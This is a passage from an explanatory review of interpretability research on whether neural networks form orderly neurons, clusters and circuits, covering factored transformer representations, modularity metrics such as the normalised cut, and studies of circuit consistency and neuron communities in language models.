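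They do cite some work on models' internals. A network trained on moves in the board game Othello kept track of the board using many narrow rules. One rule updated three squares if a particular square had just been played and two others were occupied. Anthropic's model Claude added 36 and 59 partly through a rule that "around 40" plus "around 50" is around 92. These are better examples of fracture than wrong answers are, because the models can perform well while relying on a collection of special cases. Researchers could also describe the individual pieces, so here again the trouble is with how the pieces fit together, not with whether each one makes sense.

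Thomas (2025) defends the hypothesis on theoretical grounds in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, arguing that minimising error on training data systematically produces fractured, entangled representations. But the paper leaves empirical demonstrations to future work, and other researchers have since found cases where training does the opposite.

### Transformers that separate independent factors

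Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained language-model-style networks on artificial data with a known structure. Five hidden processes ran in parallel. At each step, three of them each produced one of three symbols and the other two each produced one of four, giving 3³ × 4² = 432 possible combinations. The researchers replaced each combination with a single number. The networks saw only a sequence of these numbers and had to predict the next one, without being told that each number stood for five symbols.

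To predict well, the network has to keep track of what the sequence so far implies about the state of each process. Suppose a process has three possible states. Their probabilities add up to one, so two numbers are enough to describe them. Two such processes have nine combinations of states, which takes eight numbers in general. But if the processes are independent, the probability of each combination is a product,

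P(a, b) = P(a) × P(b),

so the network can keep two numbers for each process and needs only four.

With five processes, the difference is much larger. A joint representation, which tracks all the combinations, varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while a factored representation varies in 5 × 2 = 10. Both give perfect predictions when the processes are independent, so you couldn't tell from the outputs alone which one the network had learned.

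Shai and colleagues measured how many dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream, the running total that passes from one block of a transformer to the next. They predicted 10 for a factored representation and 135 for a joint one. The number fell from about 100 before training and settled at 11. This transformer's residual stream was only 120 numbers wide, too narrow to hold the full joint representation, but a transformer with a width of 480 gave similar results.

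They also checked whether each process had its own dimensions. They varied one process at a time and added up the dimensions each one needed, which gave 14, while all five together needed 12. The two figures would have been equal if the processes shared no dimensions, so the separation was close to complete. A network trained on processes that influenced one another in a chain also learned a factored representation, which the theory still allows in that case without any loss of accuracy.

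The last experiment made factoring lose information by replacing each token with a random one with probability ε. The network can't determine which tokens are genuine. A genuine token carries information about all five processes, and a random one carries information about none. The best estimate for one process therefore depends on the estimates for the others, and tracking the five separately loses some of the information about this dependence.

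At every level of noise, the transformers first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they slowly expanded into further dimensions and made better predictions. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards factoring, even when it makes their predictions worse. Another possible explanation for the early collapse is that the separate processes account for most of what is predictable in the data, so a network that starts with the patterns that most improve its predictions would learn the processes before the links between them.

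Shai and colleagues see their results as a reason for representational optimism. An orderly solution was available to both their transformer and the skull network, but only the transformer learned it. The difference in their data may explain much of this. There are about 10²¹ possible sequences of eight tokens, far too many to store one by one, so the transformer had to learn a rule. The skull network could fit its 65,536 pixels in any number of ways. The experimenters also built the source of the transformer's data out of separate parts, and it is an open question how closely ordinary text resembles data from such a source.

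But this optimism applies to groups of dimensions, not to neurons. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so the two dimensions for one process could be spread over all 120 numbers. As with the rotated layer, someone who examined the numbers individually might see only mixtures, even though the whole representation divides neatly into five parts.

### Training for regular neurons

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) tests adding a direct incentive for orderly neurons, since ordinary training may sometimes produce disorderly ones. Two of its four authors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also worked on the skull comparison, so the paper is not an independent check of that comparison.

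A unified factored organizer, or UFO, is a small autoencoder that trains alongside the main network. It squeezes the network's activations through a narrow bottleneck and tries to reconstruct them on the other side. A regular pattern survives the squeeze better than an irregular one, so the reconstruction error serves as a measure of disorder. The main network then minimises

L_task + λL_UFO,

where L_task is its ordinary loss, L_UFO is the reconstruction error and λ sets how much regularity counts. Training begins with λ at zero so that the network can start to learn its task first.

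Shrinking all the activations would reduce the error without making them more regular, so the method first rescales every neuron's activations to the same spread. The autoencoder could also learn to reproduce the irregular patterns, and the penalty would then no longer discourage them. To prevent this, the method trains the autoencoder only on the activations it already reconstructs best.

There are two versions for neurons. One compresses each neuron's activations across all inputs, which for a picture-drawing network means compressing the neuron's whole picture to two numbers. The other takes a single input and compresses the activations of a whole layer. (Training can also aim at other kinds of order, such as clusters of neurons that are easy to separate.)

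Sheppard and colleagues tested both on a Picbreeder butterfly. Ordinary gradient descent again produced mostly irregular neurons, although a few were clearly symmetric. With a UFO, more neurons had the butterfly's symmetry. The improvement varied with the random starting weights, and some networks failed to draw the butterfly properly. Even the successful ones drew its small body slightly less well than the ordinary network did.

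The researchers judged the neurons by eye, as they did with the skull. The version that compressed each neuron's picture also produced many neurons with nearly the same pattern. Repeating one simple pattern is an easy way to make the pictures compressible, but a unified representation should contain each thing once. These networks have neater neurons than the ordinary network, but it's less clear that they are organised like the evolved butterfly network.

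Unlike the picture experiments, the second test kept some examples out of training. A small transformer had to learn division modulo 97, where x/y is the number z that leaves the remainder x when z × y is divided by 97. For instance, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. The transformer trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems.

Networks trained on this task show grokking, meaning they generalise long after fitting the training data. In one run with weight decay and no UFO, the transformer answered 99% of the training problems correctly in under 1,000 steps, but took about 79,000 to reach 99% on the problems left out of training. Sheppard and colleagues plotted the activations of some of its neurons for every pair x and y at several points during training. The patterns were blurred and partial at first, but highly regular by the time the network generalised.

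This is some of the best evidence for the original expectation. The network answered its training problems almost perfectly both before and after it learned to generalise, and the neurons shown became orderly during that change. Ordinary training with weight decay was enough to produce this order. However, the researchers showed only selected neurons, and modular arithmetic has an unusually regular solution.

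They then measured whether a UFO made generalisation happen sooner. The figures are the median number of steps, over eight runs, before the transformer solved 99% of the problems it hadn't trained on:

| What the UFO compresses | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no UFO) | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| Each neuron, across problems | 48,000 (7 of 8 runs succeeded) | Only 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
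| A layer's neurons, on one problem | 31,000 | 66,000 |
| Each attention weight, across problems | 8,000 | 11,000 (6 of 8 runs succeeded) |
| A layer's attention weights, on one problem | 13,000 | 16,000 |

An attention weight sets how much one token draws on another. Compressing these weights helped most, cutting the number of steps the transformer needed to generalise by a factor of about 12 with weight decay and over 100 without it. Making individual neurons regular helped least. It halved the number of steps with weight decay, but without weight decay it usually prevented the transformer from generalising within the four million steps allowed.

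Control runs suggest that part of the benefit doesn't come from learning what regular patterns look like. When the researchers compressed a layer's neurons using an autoencoder with fixed random weights, the median was 41,000 steps, compared with 31,000 for the trained autoencoder and 98,000 for none. Forcing a layer's activations into a few dimensions apparently helps even if the dimensions are arbitrary. The comparison counts only the transformer's steps, not the autoencoder's extra computation, and the researchers chose each version's settings by trial and error.

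Training for regularity helped, but mostly when it applied to attention or to whole layers. The transformer without a UFO also reached 99% in every run, so the training only made learning faster. Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge that the version for single neurons doesn't scale, because its autoencoder needs a separate slot for every possible input. This is practical for 9,312 division problems but not for text. The version for whole layers doesn't have this problem, but they haven't yet tried it on a large language model.

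## Groups of neurons found from their connections

A network with disorderly neurons may still divide into orderly parts. The transformers that learned to track five hidden processes represented each one in a nearly separate group of dimensions, although no process needed its own neurons. If a network instead kept the processes in nearly separate groups of neurons, its strongest connections would presumably run within those groups, and an analyst could find the groups from the weights alone.

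### Designed and emergent modularity

A network is modular if it divides into parts that work fairly independently. Engineers can design it that way, for instance by joining several networks trained for different purposes. Modularity can also emerge during training, even in a network where every neuron could have connected strongly to everything in the next layer. To be worth studying, an emergent group of neurons should also have its own function, and strong connections alone don't show that it does.

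Brains are the main reason people expect modularity to emerge. Neuroscientists have matched language, memory and emotional responses to particular regions, often without learning how those regions work. If researchers could match groups of neurons in a network to behaviours in the same way, they might be able to remove the group behind an unwanted behaviour without first understanding its neurons. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) gives another reason to look for modules. To understand a network as a program with several steps, and not just as a collection of features, researchers need parts that work independently enough to study one at a time.

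The comparison with brains is imperfect because connections in a standard network have no length. In a brain, long nerve fibres use space and energy, so keeping neurons that work together close to each other saves both. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) conjecture in *Seeing is Believing* that artificial networks are less modular than brains because of a symmetry that brains lack: two neurons in a layer can swap places, keeping all their connections, without changing the loss or the usual penalties on the weights. Their training method gives neurons positions in space and penalises long connections, and it produced modular networks on many simple tasks.

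The objection removes one reason to expect modularity, but others remain. Weight decay penalises strong connections and pruning deletes weak ones, whatever their length. Neurons also don't need to be neighbours to form a cluster; they only need strong connections to each other. Whether ordinary training produces clusters is therefore an empirical question.

### The normalised cut

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated a trained network as a graph in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. Each neuron is a point, and the link between two neurons in neighbouring layers is as strong as the absolute value of the weight between them. In a convolutional network, where a grid of weights connects one feature map to another, the strength is the sum of the absolute values in the grid. The graph leaves out biases, the signs of the weights and any information about the data.

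They scored a division into clusters X₁ to X_k by its normalised cut:

n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k)/vol(X_k).

W(X) is the total strength of the links that leave cluster X. The volume vol(X) is the total strength of all the links attached to neurons in X. A link inside the cluster counts twice towards the volume because both of its ends are in X. A low score means most of the total link strength is in links inside the clusters.

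For example, suppose a network has neurons a and c in one layer and b and d in the next, with links a–b of strength 3, b–c of strength 1 and c–d of strength 3. If the clusters are {a, b} and {c, d}, only the link b–c runs between them. Each cluster has a volume of 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, so the score is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7, or about 0.29. If the clusters are {a, c} and {b, d}, every link runs between them and the score is 7/7 + 7/7 = 2. This second division separates the two layers, and it gets the worst possible score because neurons in the same layer have no links to each other.

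The score divided by the number of clusters is the average share of a cluster's link strength that goes to other clusters. In the example, this is 14% for the good division and 100% for the bad one.

A real network has too many possible divisions to score them all. Spectral clustering avoids this by giving each neuron a number, chosen so that strongly linked neurons get similar numbers. The numbers come from an eigenvector of a matrix built from the links. For the four neurons a, b, c and d, they are 4, 3, −3 and −4, and the large gap in the middle separates {a, b} from {c, d}. To find more than two clusters, the method gives each neuron several numbers and groups the neurons whose numbers are close. It can miss the best division, but it is fast enough for large networks.

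### Trained networks and their shuffled copies

Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 clusters and compared its score with two controls. The first was the score of untrained networks with the same design. The second was the score of 50 copies of each trained network, with the weights randomly shuffled within every layer. The second control is stricter because a few weights that are much larger than the rest of their layer will tie some neurons together wherever they are, so even a random arrangement can look clustered. If a network scores lower than its shuffled copies, the difference is due to the arrangement of its weights and not only their sizes.

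They trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing. Some networks had dropout, weight decay or an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of each weight. After the main training, the researchers continued to train the networks while pruning them, until 90% of the weights were zero. They also trained a small convolutional network on the same pictures and a larger one, of the VGG design, on CIFAR-10. The table gives the number of networks that were more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffled copies:

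| Networks | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no penalty or dropout only | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Fully connected, weight decay | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Fully connected, L1 penalty | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Small convolutional, all training methods | 13 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, all training methods | 1 of 25 | 9 of 25 |

All nine pruned VGG networks that succeeded had dropout, and only one network with both dropout and pruning failed. VGG networks trained without any of these methods were far less clusterable than their shuffled copies, with an average score of 8.2 against 3.8. The count for weight decay also depends on the researchers' decision to retrain some of those networks, which had scores near zero because a few small groups of neurons were almost cut off from the rest. The researchers retrained them until this no longer happened.

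Even where every network divided into clusters more cleanly than its shuffled copies, the clusters were far from separate. In untrained fully connected networks, about 86% of the average cluster's link strength went to neurons outside it. Training on digits without dropout or a penalty lowered this to 84%, and pruning lowered it to 74%. With both dropout and pruning it was 70%, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. A cluster with more than two thirds of its link strength going outside it can hardly be studied in isolation.

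Filan and colleagues also examined six networks that other people had trained on ImageNet, this time with 100 shuffled copies of each. All six were more clusterable than at least 99 of their copies, but the differences were small. In VGG-16, 65% of link strength left the average cluster, against 68% in its copies. In ResNet-50, the figures were 34.4% and 34.9%, a difference that was detectable because the copies hardly varied. Inception-V3, a later relative of InceptionV1, had the lowest percentage of the six, probably because its designers had divided it into branches.

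### Where the clusters come from

Gradient descent doesn't produce clusters automatically. When Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, the networks learned nothing and were no more clusterable than before training. The researchers then cut the number of images to 3,000 and trained for longer, which let networks without dropout memorise every label. All ten of these networks were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies, and about as clusterable as networks trained on real digits.

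Clusters of this kind therefore do not show that a network is well trained. A network that has memorised noise has no sensible sub-task for its clusters to perform, yet its normalised cut would not distinguish it from a good digit classifier.

The task seems to have some influence. Filan and colleagues made pictures of two digits side by side. In one version both digits were the same, and that digit was the label. In the other the digits were unrelated and the label was the last digit of their sum, so a network could process the halves separately before combining them. After pruning, the networks trained to add the digits beat their shuffled copies by a wider margin (8.5 against 9.2) than the networks trained on matching digits did (8.9 against 9.0).

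If different kinds of input led to different clusters, a network trained on both digits and pictures of vertical lines should have been more clusterable than one trained on either alone. This prediction also failed, because the network's clusterability fell between that of the other two.

Clusters can also come from the starting weights. In another experiment, the researchers assigned neurons to ten random groups and strengthened the connections within each group before training. After training on digits and pruning, the networks were as accurate as usual and had an average score of 5.8, against 9.2 for their shuffled copies. Since the groups were random, a network can evidently have strong clusters for reasons unrelated to its task.

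### Importance and coherence

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) used two tests to look for evidence that clusters do something recognisable, which the normalised cut can't show. A cluster is important if ablating all of it lowers accuracy, and coherent if its neurons respond to related things. In a perfectly modular network, where each necessary sub-task belonged to exactly one cluster, every cluster would pass both tests.

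The researchers clustered neurons using either the weights or the correlations between the neurons' activations. They did this for the whole network at once and for one layer at a time, which made four methods. They split any cluster that spanned several layers into one group per layer. Each group had 19 controls, each a random set of the same number of neurons from the same layer. This is a good control because removing any forty neurons from a layer will usually do some damage.

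For each group, they recorded its rank p among the 20, as a fraction close to 0 for the best and close to 1 for the worst. They combined the n groups of a network into what they call the Fisher statistic:

−(1/n)(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ).

The statistic would be about 0.98 if the groups were no different from random ones. Because of the logarithm, it depends mostly on the best groups. If three groups out of ten did more damage than all their controls and the other seven did less than all of theirs, the statistic would be 1.12, still above chance. A high value therefore shows that unusually many groups did more damage than nearly all their controls, but it is little guide to the typical group.

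To measure the typical group's effect, the researchers averaged 2x/(x + μ) across groups, where x is a group's result and μ is the average result of its controls. The ratio is 1 if a group matches its controls and 1.33 if it does twice as much damage.

The Fisher statistic for importance ranged from 1.10 to 2.54 across all five kinds of network and all four methods, always above 0.98. But the average comparison was above 1 in only 7 of the 20 cases. In VGG-16, trained on ImageNet, clusters found from the weights of the whole network averaged 1.21, or about one and a half times the damage of a random group. With the same method, VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.68, or about half the damage. Some clusters in those smaller networks were unusually important, though most mattered less than random neurons.

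To test coherence, Hod and colleagues generated an image that drove all the neurons in a group as strongly as possible. Neurons that respond to related things should be easier to drive together. The Fisher statistic was again above 0.98 in all 20 cases, and this time 16 of them had an average comparison above 1. In the two VGG networks trained on ImageNet, the images drove the clusters roughly 10% to 20% more strongly than they drove random groups. The figure was about 100% for VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 when the clusters came from correlated activations. Clusters from weights give a fairer test than these, because a method that groups neurons with correlated activations will naturally find neurons that the same image can drive.

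Another flaw in the measure is that it adds up the absolute values of the neurons' inputs to the ReLU, so an image can raise the score by pushing a neuron's input far below zero, where its activation is zero. Two neurons could therefore count as coherent when the image activates one strongly and the other not at all.

Hod and colleagues also checked whether clusters specialise in particular classes, by measuring how much the damage from an ablation varied from class to class. In all 20 cases, the damage varied less for the average cluster than for its random controls. So a typical cluster doesn't specialise in one class, such as trucks or ships, though it could still detect a feature that many classes share, as the curve detectors in InceptionV1 do.

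The clearest example of a cluster with a recognisable function comes from a task designed to produce such clusters. Hod and colleagues trained fully connected networks to add two digits shown side by side, clustered the neurons in the first hidden layer, and mapped the pixels each cluster responded to. Nearly every cluster responded mainly to one half of the picture, while random groups of neurons showed much less preference for either half.

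A cluster might pass these tests because its neurons are copies of each other. Hod and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that this was the whole explanation. Copies should be easier to find from correlated activations than from weights, but clusters found from activations didn't do consistently better on the tests. They also trained VGG networks without dropout or weight decay, which should contain fewer copies, and found that removing the average cluster from these networks did relatively more damage. Their coherence results for the same networks are hard to rely on because the paper prints identical figures for coherence and importance, apparently by mistake.

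Filan, whose thesis includes this work, concludes that some, but not all, of the groups found by clustering are important and coherent. Hod and colleagues recommend using the tests to screen for groups that deserve a closer look, because a high score doesn't identify the group's sub-task.

### What drives a neuron and what it affects

Clustering by weights treats a neuron's incoming and outgoing connections alike, but the two can suggest different groups. For example, two neurons in a digit classifier might both fire when there is a loop at the top of the picture, but one makes the answer "9" more likely and the other "8". They would be in the same group if we grouped neurons by what makes them fire, but not if we grouped them by their effect on the output.

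In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) tested how much the choice matters. They trained 270 small networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, on handwritten digits, using varying amounts of dropout, weight decay and L1 penalty. They kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy on new digits, and used 500 untrained networks as a control.

Two of the four similarity measures are based on what drives the neurons. Neurons count as similar if their activations rise and fall together across pictures, or if small changes to the same pixels affect them. The other two are based on the neurons' effects, so neurons count as similar if they affect the same outputs, or if changing one alters how much the loss depends on the other. Each measure has two versions, one of which gives highly variable neurons more influence, for eight in total.

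For each measure, the researchers looked for the grouping with the highest modularity score, Q. Q is the share of all similarity that lies within groups, minus the share expected there by chance. If the link strengths in the four-neuron example were similarities, the groups {a, b} and {c, d} would contain 12/14 of the total. Each group has half of all the link ends, so the share expected by chance would be ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½, and Q would be 12/14 − ½ ≈ 0.36.

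The upstream measures usually produced similar groupings of neurons, as did the downstream measures. But upstream groupings poorly predicted downstream groupings of the same layer, and training reduced this disagreement only slightly. Training created much of the agreement among the upstream measures. The downstream measures largely agreed even in untrained networks, so their agreement is weak evidence that the network has learned anything.

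The distinction between describable and causally confirmed neurons also applies to groups. A researcher could collect the neurons that fire on loops, describe the group accurately, and still be wrong to treat it as one part of the network's calculation. It is unclear how far this extends beyond digits. Lange and colleagues point out that digit recognition may not have a meaningful modular solution, and their networks were tiny.

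Lange and colleagues also found that dropout raised Q more than weight decay or the L1 penalty did, although they had predicted that it would lower modularity by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of groups hardly changed, but the neurons within each group became near-copies of one another, which fits the signs of copying that Morcos and colleagues saw in networks with dropout. Lange and colleagues suggest that this copying may also explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' networks more clusterable. If so, part of that effect has little to do with dividing a task into sub-tasks.

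### Training a network to separate its clusters

If ordinary training leaves clusters entangled, there are reasons to doubt that forcing them apart would make them easier to understand. Lange and colleagues cite an experiment by Béna and Goodman in which very sparse connections between modules didn't always make the modules process different information. Separation may even hinder the network, because different functions often need to share information. For instance, knowing what an object is helps to locate it in a cluttered scene.

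Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tried it. They measured clusterability in a layer as

C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

In the four-neuron example, the good division has C = (9 + 9)/(9 + 1 + 9) = 0.95. Squaring the weights makes large ones count for more than they do in the normalised cut. For k clusters of equal size, random weights give a C of about 1/k.

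Ordinary networks did barely better than this. The best division of a CIFAR-10 network into two clusters had a C of about 0.6, where chance gives 0.5. The language model Pythia-70m scored 0.24 with four clusters, slightly below the chance level of 0.25. The researchers then trained networks to minimise

L_task − λC,

with L_task as before and λ now setting how much separation counts. After two passes through the fine-tuning data, Pythia's score with four clusters had risen to 0.97.

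In these experiments, Golechha and colleagues divided each layer into four equal blocks of neurons, because they had found that starting from the network's own clusters brought no lasting benefit. They therefore set the boundaries of the clusters themselves, and training determined only what went inside them.

Separating the clusters often caused little or no loss of accuracy. A small transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 perfectly with every part fully separated. Golechha and colleagues conclude that performance didn't fall on the models and tasks they investigated, but in their results, a Gemma language model that they fine-tuned on chemistry questions did worse with separated clusters.

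For each class in CIFAR-10, the researchers removed connections one after another as long as the network could still recognise the class. The circuits that remained had on average 61% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the separated one. By their count, connections between clusters make up only 0.37% of the network's parameters, so deleting those connections alone can't explain the difference.

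It may still follow almost automatically from the separation. In this network, each of the 64 neurons that feed the next hidden layer has 4,096 incoming weights. If the clusters in these two layers are completely separate and a class needs only one of the four clusters, that class doesn't need 48 of the 64 neurons, whose incoming weights make up 72% of the network. A few missing connections can therefore make many others irrelevant. The smaller circuit is quicker to search, but its remaining connections are no easier to understand.

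**Specialisation.** Golechha and colleagues automatically tested what each cluster contributed by switching off either that cluster or all the others. In the separated CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising trucks. But the blocks of neurons in the ordinary network also specialised in particular classes, so this result is not good evidence that separation produces specialists. In Gemma, the clusters hardly specialised in categories of chemistry question, with or without the extra training.

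The results for the language model GPT-2 are harder to interpret. With only one cluster of a layer switched on, the separated model failed on about 80% of the examples, and the ordinary model did much better. Another test is reported in a chart. According to the main text, the chart shows that in the separated model one or two clusters could each solve most examples alone, compared with three or four in the ordinary model. An appendix gives the opposite reading, describing the chart as a count of the clusters that failed. The chart can't support either conclusion until it is clear which reading is right.

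The modular addition model shows most clearly that separating a network's neurons into clusters is different from understanding how the network works. Its representation of the numbers contained nearly the same pattern of sine and cosine waves that earlier researchers had found in an ordinary network, which suggests that both networks use the same algorithm. The explanation of how the network adds came from studying those waves, before anyone separated the clusters.

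Golechha and colleagues suggest that they may have looked for specialisation at the wrong level of detail. A cluster could perform a sub-task that cuts across classes of pictures or categories of chemistry question, in which case comparing accuracy by category would miss it. To find it, researchers would need a method that doesn't require listing the possible sub-tasks in advance.

### Neurons and clusters in the same network

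None of these studies tested whether groups inherit sensible behaviour from their neurons. Filan and colleagues measured connections, not what any neuron responds to. Lange and colleagues compared pairs of neurons, but two neurons can be very similar even if neither can be described. Hod and colleagues, and Golechha and colleagues, measured what groups do but didn't check whether the individual neurons had accurate descriptions.

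Hod and colleagues took their clusters and random control groups from the same layers, so the clusters can't have had much better neurons on average. When clusters were more coherent than random groups, the difference must have come mainly from which neurons were grouped together. This suggests that describable neurons are not enough to make a group coherent, although they might still be necessary.

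A proper test would score a description of every neuron on new inputs, and separately score a description of each cluster by how well it predicts the effect of ablating that cluster. If clusters inherit sensible behaviour from their neurons, people should be best at predicting the effects of ablating the clusters whose neurons are easiest to describe. Comparing the clusters with random groups of equally describable neurons would show whether the clustering itself adds anything. The networks that memorised noise would be a useful further control.

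## Groups of neurons found from their effect on behaviour

Finding a circuit, unlike clustering a network by its connections, starts with choosing a behaviour, such as adding two numbers. Researchers collect prompts that call for the behaviour and pair each one with a prompt that has the same form but a different right answer. They then keep the units (neurons or larger components) with the highest attribution scores.

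A group chosen this way will look coherent in some respects because the researchers kept only units that seem to affect the chosen behaviour. Removing the group should therefore damage that behaviour, and confirming this on new prompts does little more than rule out luck. A unit may matter for addition only because the model needs it for everything. The prompts may also fail to reveal a neuron's other meanings, as with the verb circuits that Arora and colleagues found.

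If a circuit is the model's method for addition, most of its units should recur across addition problems, and removing them should harm addition much more than unrelated tasks. A description of how the circuit works should also predict what the model does on prompts that researchers didn't use to find the circuit. Researchers can run the first two tests without understanding any of the units, but they need to understand at least some of them to make the prediction.

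### Consistency and specificity

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured recurrence and selective damage in five language models (two Gemma 2, two Llama 3.2 and one Qwen3). The models had to add two-digit numbers, evaluate logical expressions, work out which of two named people received something, find an object's colour in a passage, and answer easy and difficult science questions.

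One set of circuits consists of neurons, and another consists of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Each attention block contains several heads, which work in parallel. Each model has at least 229,000 neurons but only 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, so the second set of circuits is much coarser.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani listed the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. The units on at least half of these lists made up the task's circuit. Consistency, or "reuse", is the average share of a list that belongs to the circuit. If each list has 100 units and an average of 80 are in the circuit, reuse is 80%.

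They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. The control was a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and blocks:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

The specificity gap is how much a task's accuracy falls when its own circuit is removed, minus the average fall when other tasks' circuits are removed. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by 25 points on average, the gap is 35 points. A gap of zero would mean that the addition circuit matters no more for addition than the other circuits do on average.

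| Circuits made of | Attribution method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The coarse circuits recur reliably but are barely specific to the task. In Gemma 2 2B, this was almost inevitable. Each circuit contained 24 units, ten per cent of the model's 234 heads and blocks, and on average at least 20 of the units selected by integrated gradients were MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so even choosing among them at random would produce high reuse and very little specificity. This only partly explains the result, because the circuits in Llama and Qwen contained many more heads and their gaps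 were also close to zero.

Li and Subramani also removed only the heads and blocks that were in one task's circuit and not in another's. This generally harmed other tasks about as much as the task whose circuit contained them. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when its components were removed, while the other tasks lost 25%. The circuits also depended heavily on the attribution method. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two methods' coarse circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while integrated gradients' circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

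Neuron circuits showed the reverse pattern. Disabling them damaged their own task far more than others, but few of their neurons recurred. The reuse figure somewhat exaggerates how few, because each list for Gemma 2 2B contains about 24,000 neurons. If only 200 neurons mattered for a task and all of them recurred every time, reuse would still be below 1%. But requiring neurons to appear in at least 85% of the lists instead of half cut necessity from about 0.5 to between 0.05 and 0.19, so much of what a task depends on seems to change from one example to the next.

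Li and Subramani tested sparse autoencoder features only in Gemma 2 2B, where the features behaved much like neurons. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for that model's neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. A task lost 28.3% more of its accuracy when its own features were removed than when another task's were, compared with 29.7% for neurons. The main advantage of features was that their circuits were smaller, averaging 226 features instead of 2,242 neurons.

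A group of features can recur across a task's examples without being needed for the correct answer. In a task of naming who received something, removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own highest-scoring features made the correct name much less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that identify the name vary from example to example.

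In a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, reuse was highest near the start of training and then declined, so consistency is not a sign of good training either. However, the model's accuracy was around chance for most of that time.

Li and Subramani conclude that heads and blocks are too coarse to isolate how a model does a task, and that neurons are too fine to characterise the task as a whole. They still think circuits are useful, but they don't think that worse performance after removing a circuit shows that it is a stable mechanism specific to the task. They also suggest that the overlap between circuits for different tasks may not be a flaw, because a model might generalise well by using the same general-purpose operations for many tasks. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters and none of the tasks needed several steps of written reasoning, so larger models or harder tasks may give different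 results.

### Neuron communities

The researcher's choice of task may itself be part of the trouble, since nothing guarantees that a model divides its work into "addition" and "science questions". Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups in Llama 3.1 8B without naming a behaviour first:

1. Run the model on ten million prompts and score every neuron at the last token by its activation times the slope of the log probability of the model's own top prediction, ignoring the sign.
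2. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
3. Link two neurons if they appear together on many more prompts than their individual frequencies would predict.
4. Divide the resulting graph into communities of strongly linked neurons, using six settings that favour larger or smaller groups.

Most of the prompts were web text, encyclopaedia articles and mathematics. The researchers also added about half a million prompts aimed at behaviours already known to depend on few neurons, so their prior choices partly shaped the search.

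They tested the communities on about nine million new prompts and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. A community explains a prompt if removing the community changes the prediction a lot, but removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers changes it very little. Removing the community and those other neurons together must also change the prediction, since otherwise those layers wouldn't matter for the prompt. Seventeen neurons that score highly on more than a fifth of all prompts don't count as members, and those in the tested layers stay on when the others are removed.

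At one of the six settings alone, the search found 5,281 communities that each explained at least ten new prompts. Communities from all six settings together explained 10.3% of the new prompts in at least one layer, and 3.3% in at least twelve layers. In a smaller run, the figure was 9.9% for real communities and 2.9% for groups of the same sizes with shuffled members. The shuffled groups probably reached 2.9% because they still consisted of influential neurons.

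One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but without the six neurons it is "crucial". To check the description, Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had explained them. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, keeping only these six and four of the always-active neurons gave 0.053. The description therefore correctly predicts where removing the group as a whole will do damage.

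The six neurons are partly interchangeable. With the other neurons in their layers already off, removing any one of the six left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, while removing all six raised it to 4.56. Other communities depend more on single neurons. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

A language model wrote the descriptions of the 5,281 communities. For each one, it saw up to 100 prompts that the community explained, along with the studied model's predictions before and after the community was removed. It didn't see what the individual neurons respond to. Shilov and colleagues warn that the descriptions may be wrong or too broad, and they didn't test most of them the way they tested the "an" community.

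A group's description may not resemble those of its neurons. About a fifth of the communities suppress a particular word, such as "fractions", that the model would otherwise overuse in unrelated contexts. This effect on the output can be described in a few words, but the inputs that activate the neurons may have nothing obvious in common. In the "an" community, by contrast, all six neurons may favour words that start with vowels. The group's description would then follow from the neurons' descriptions, but nobody has checked this.

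### Supernodes

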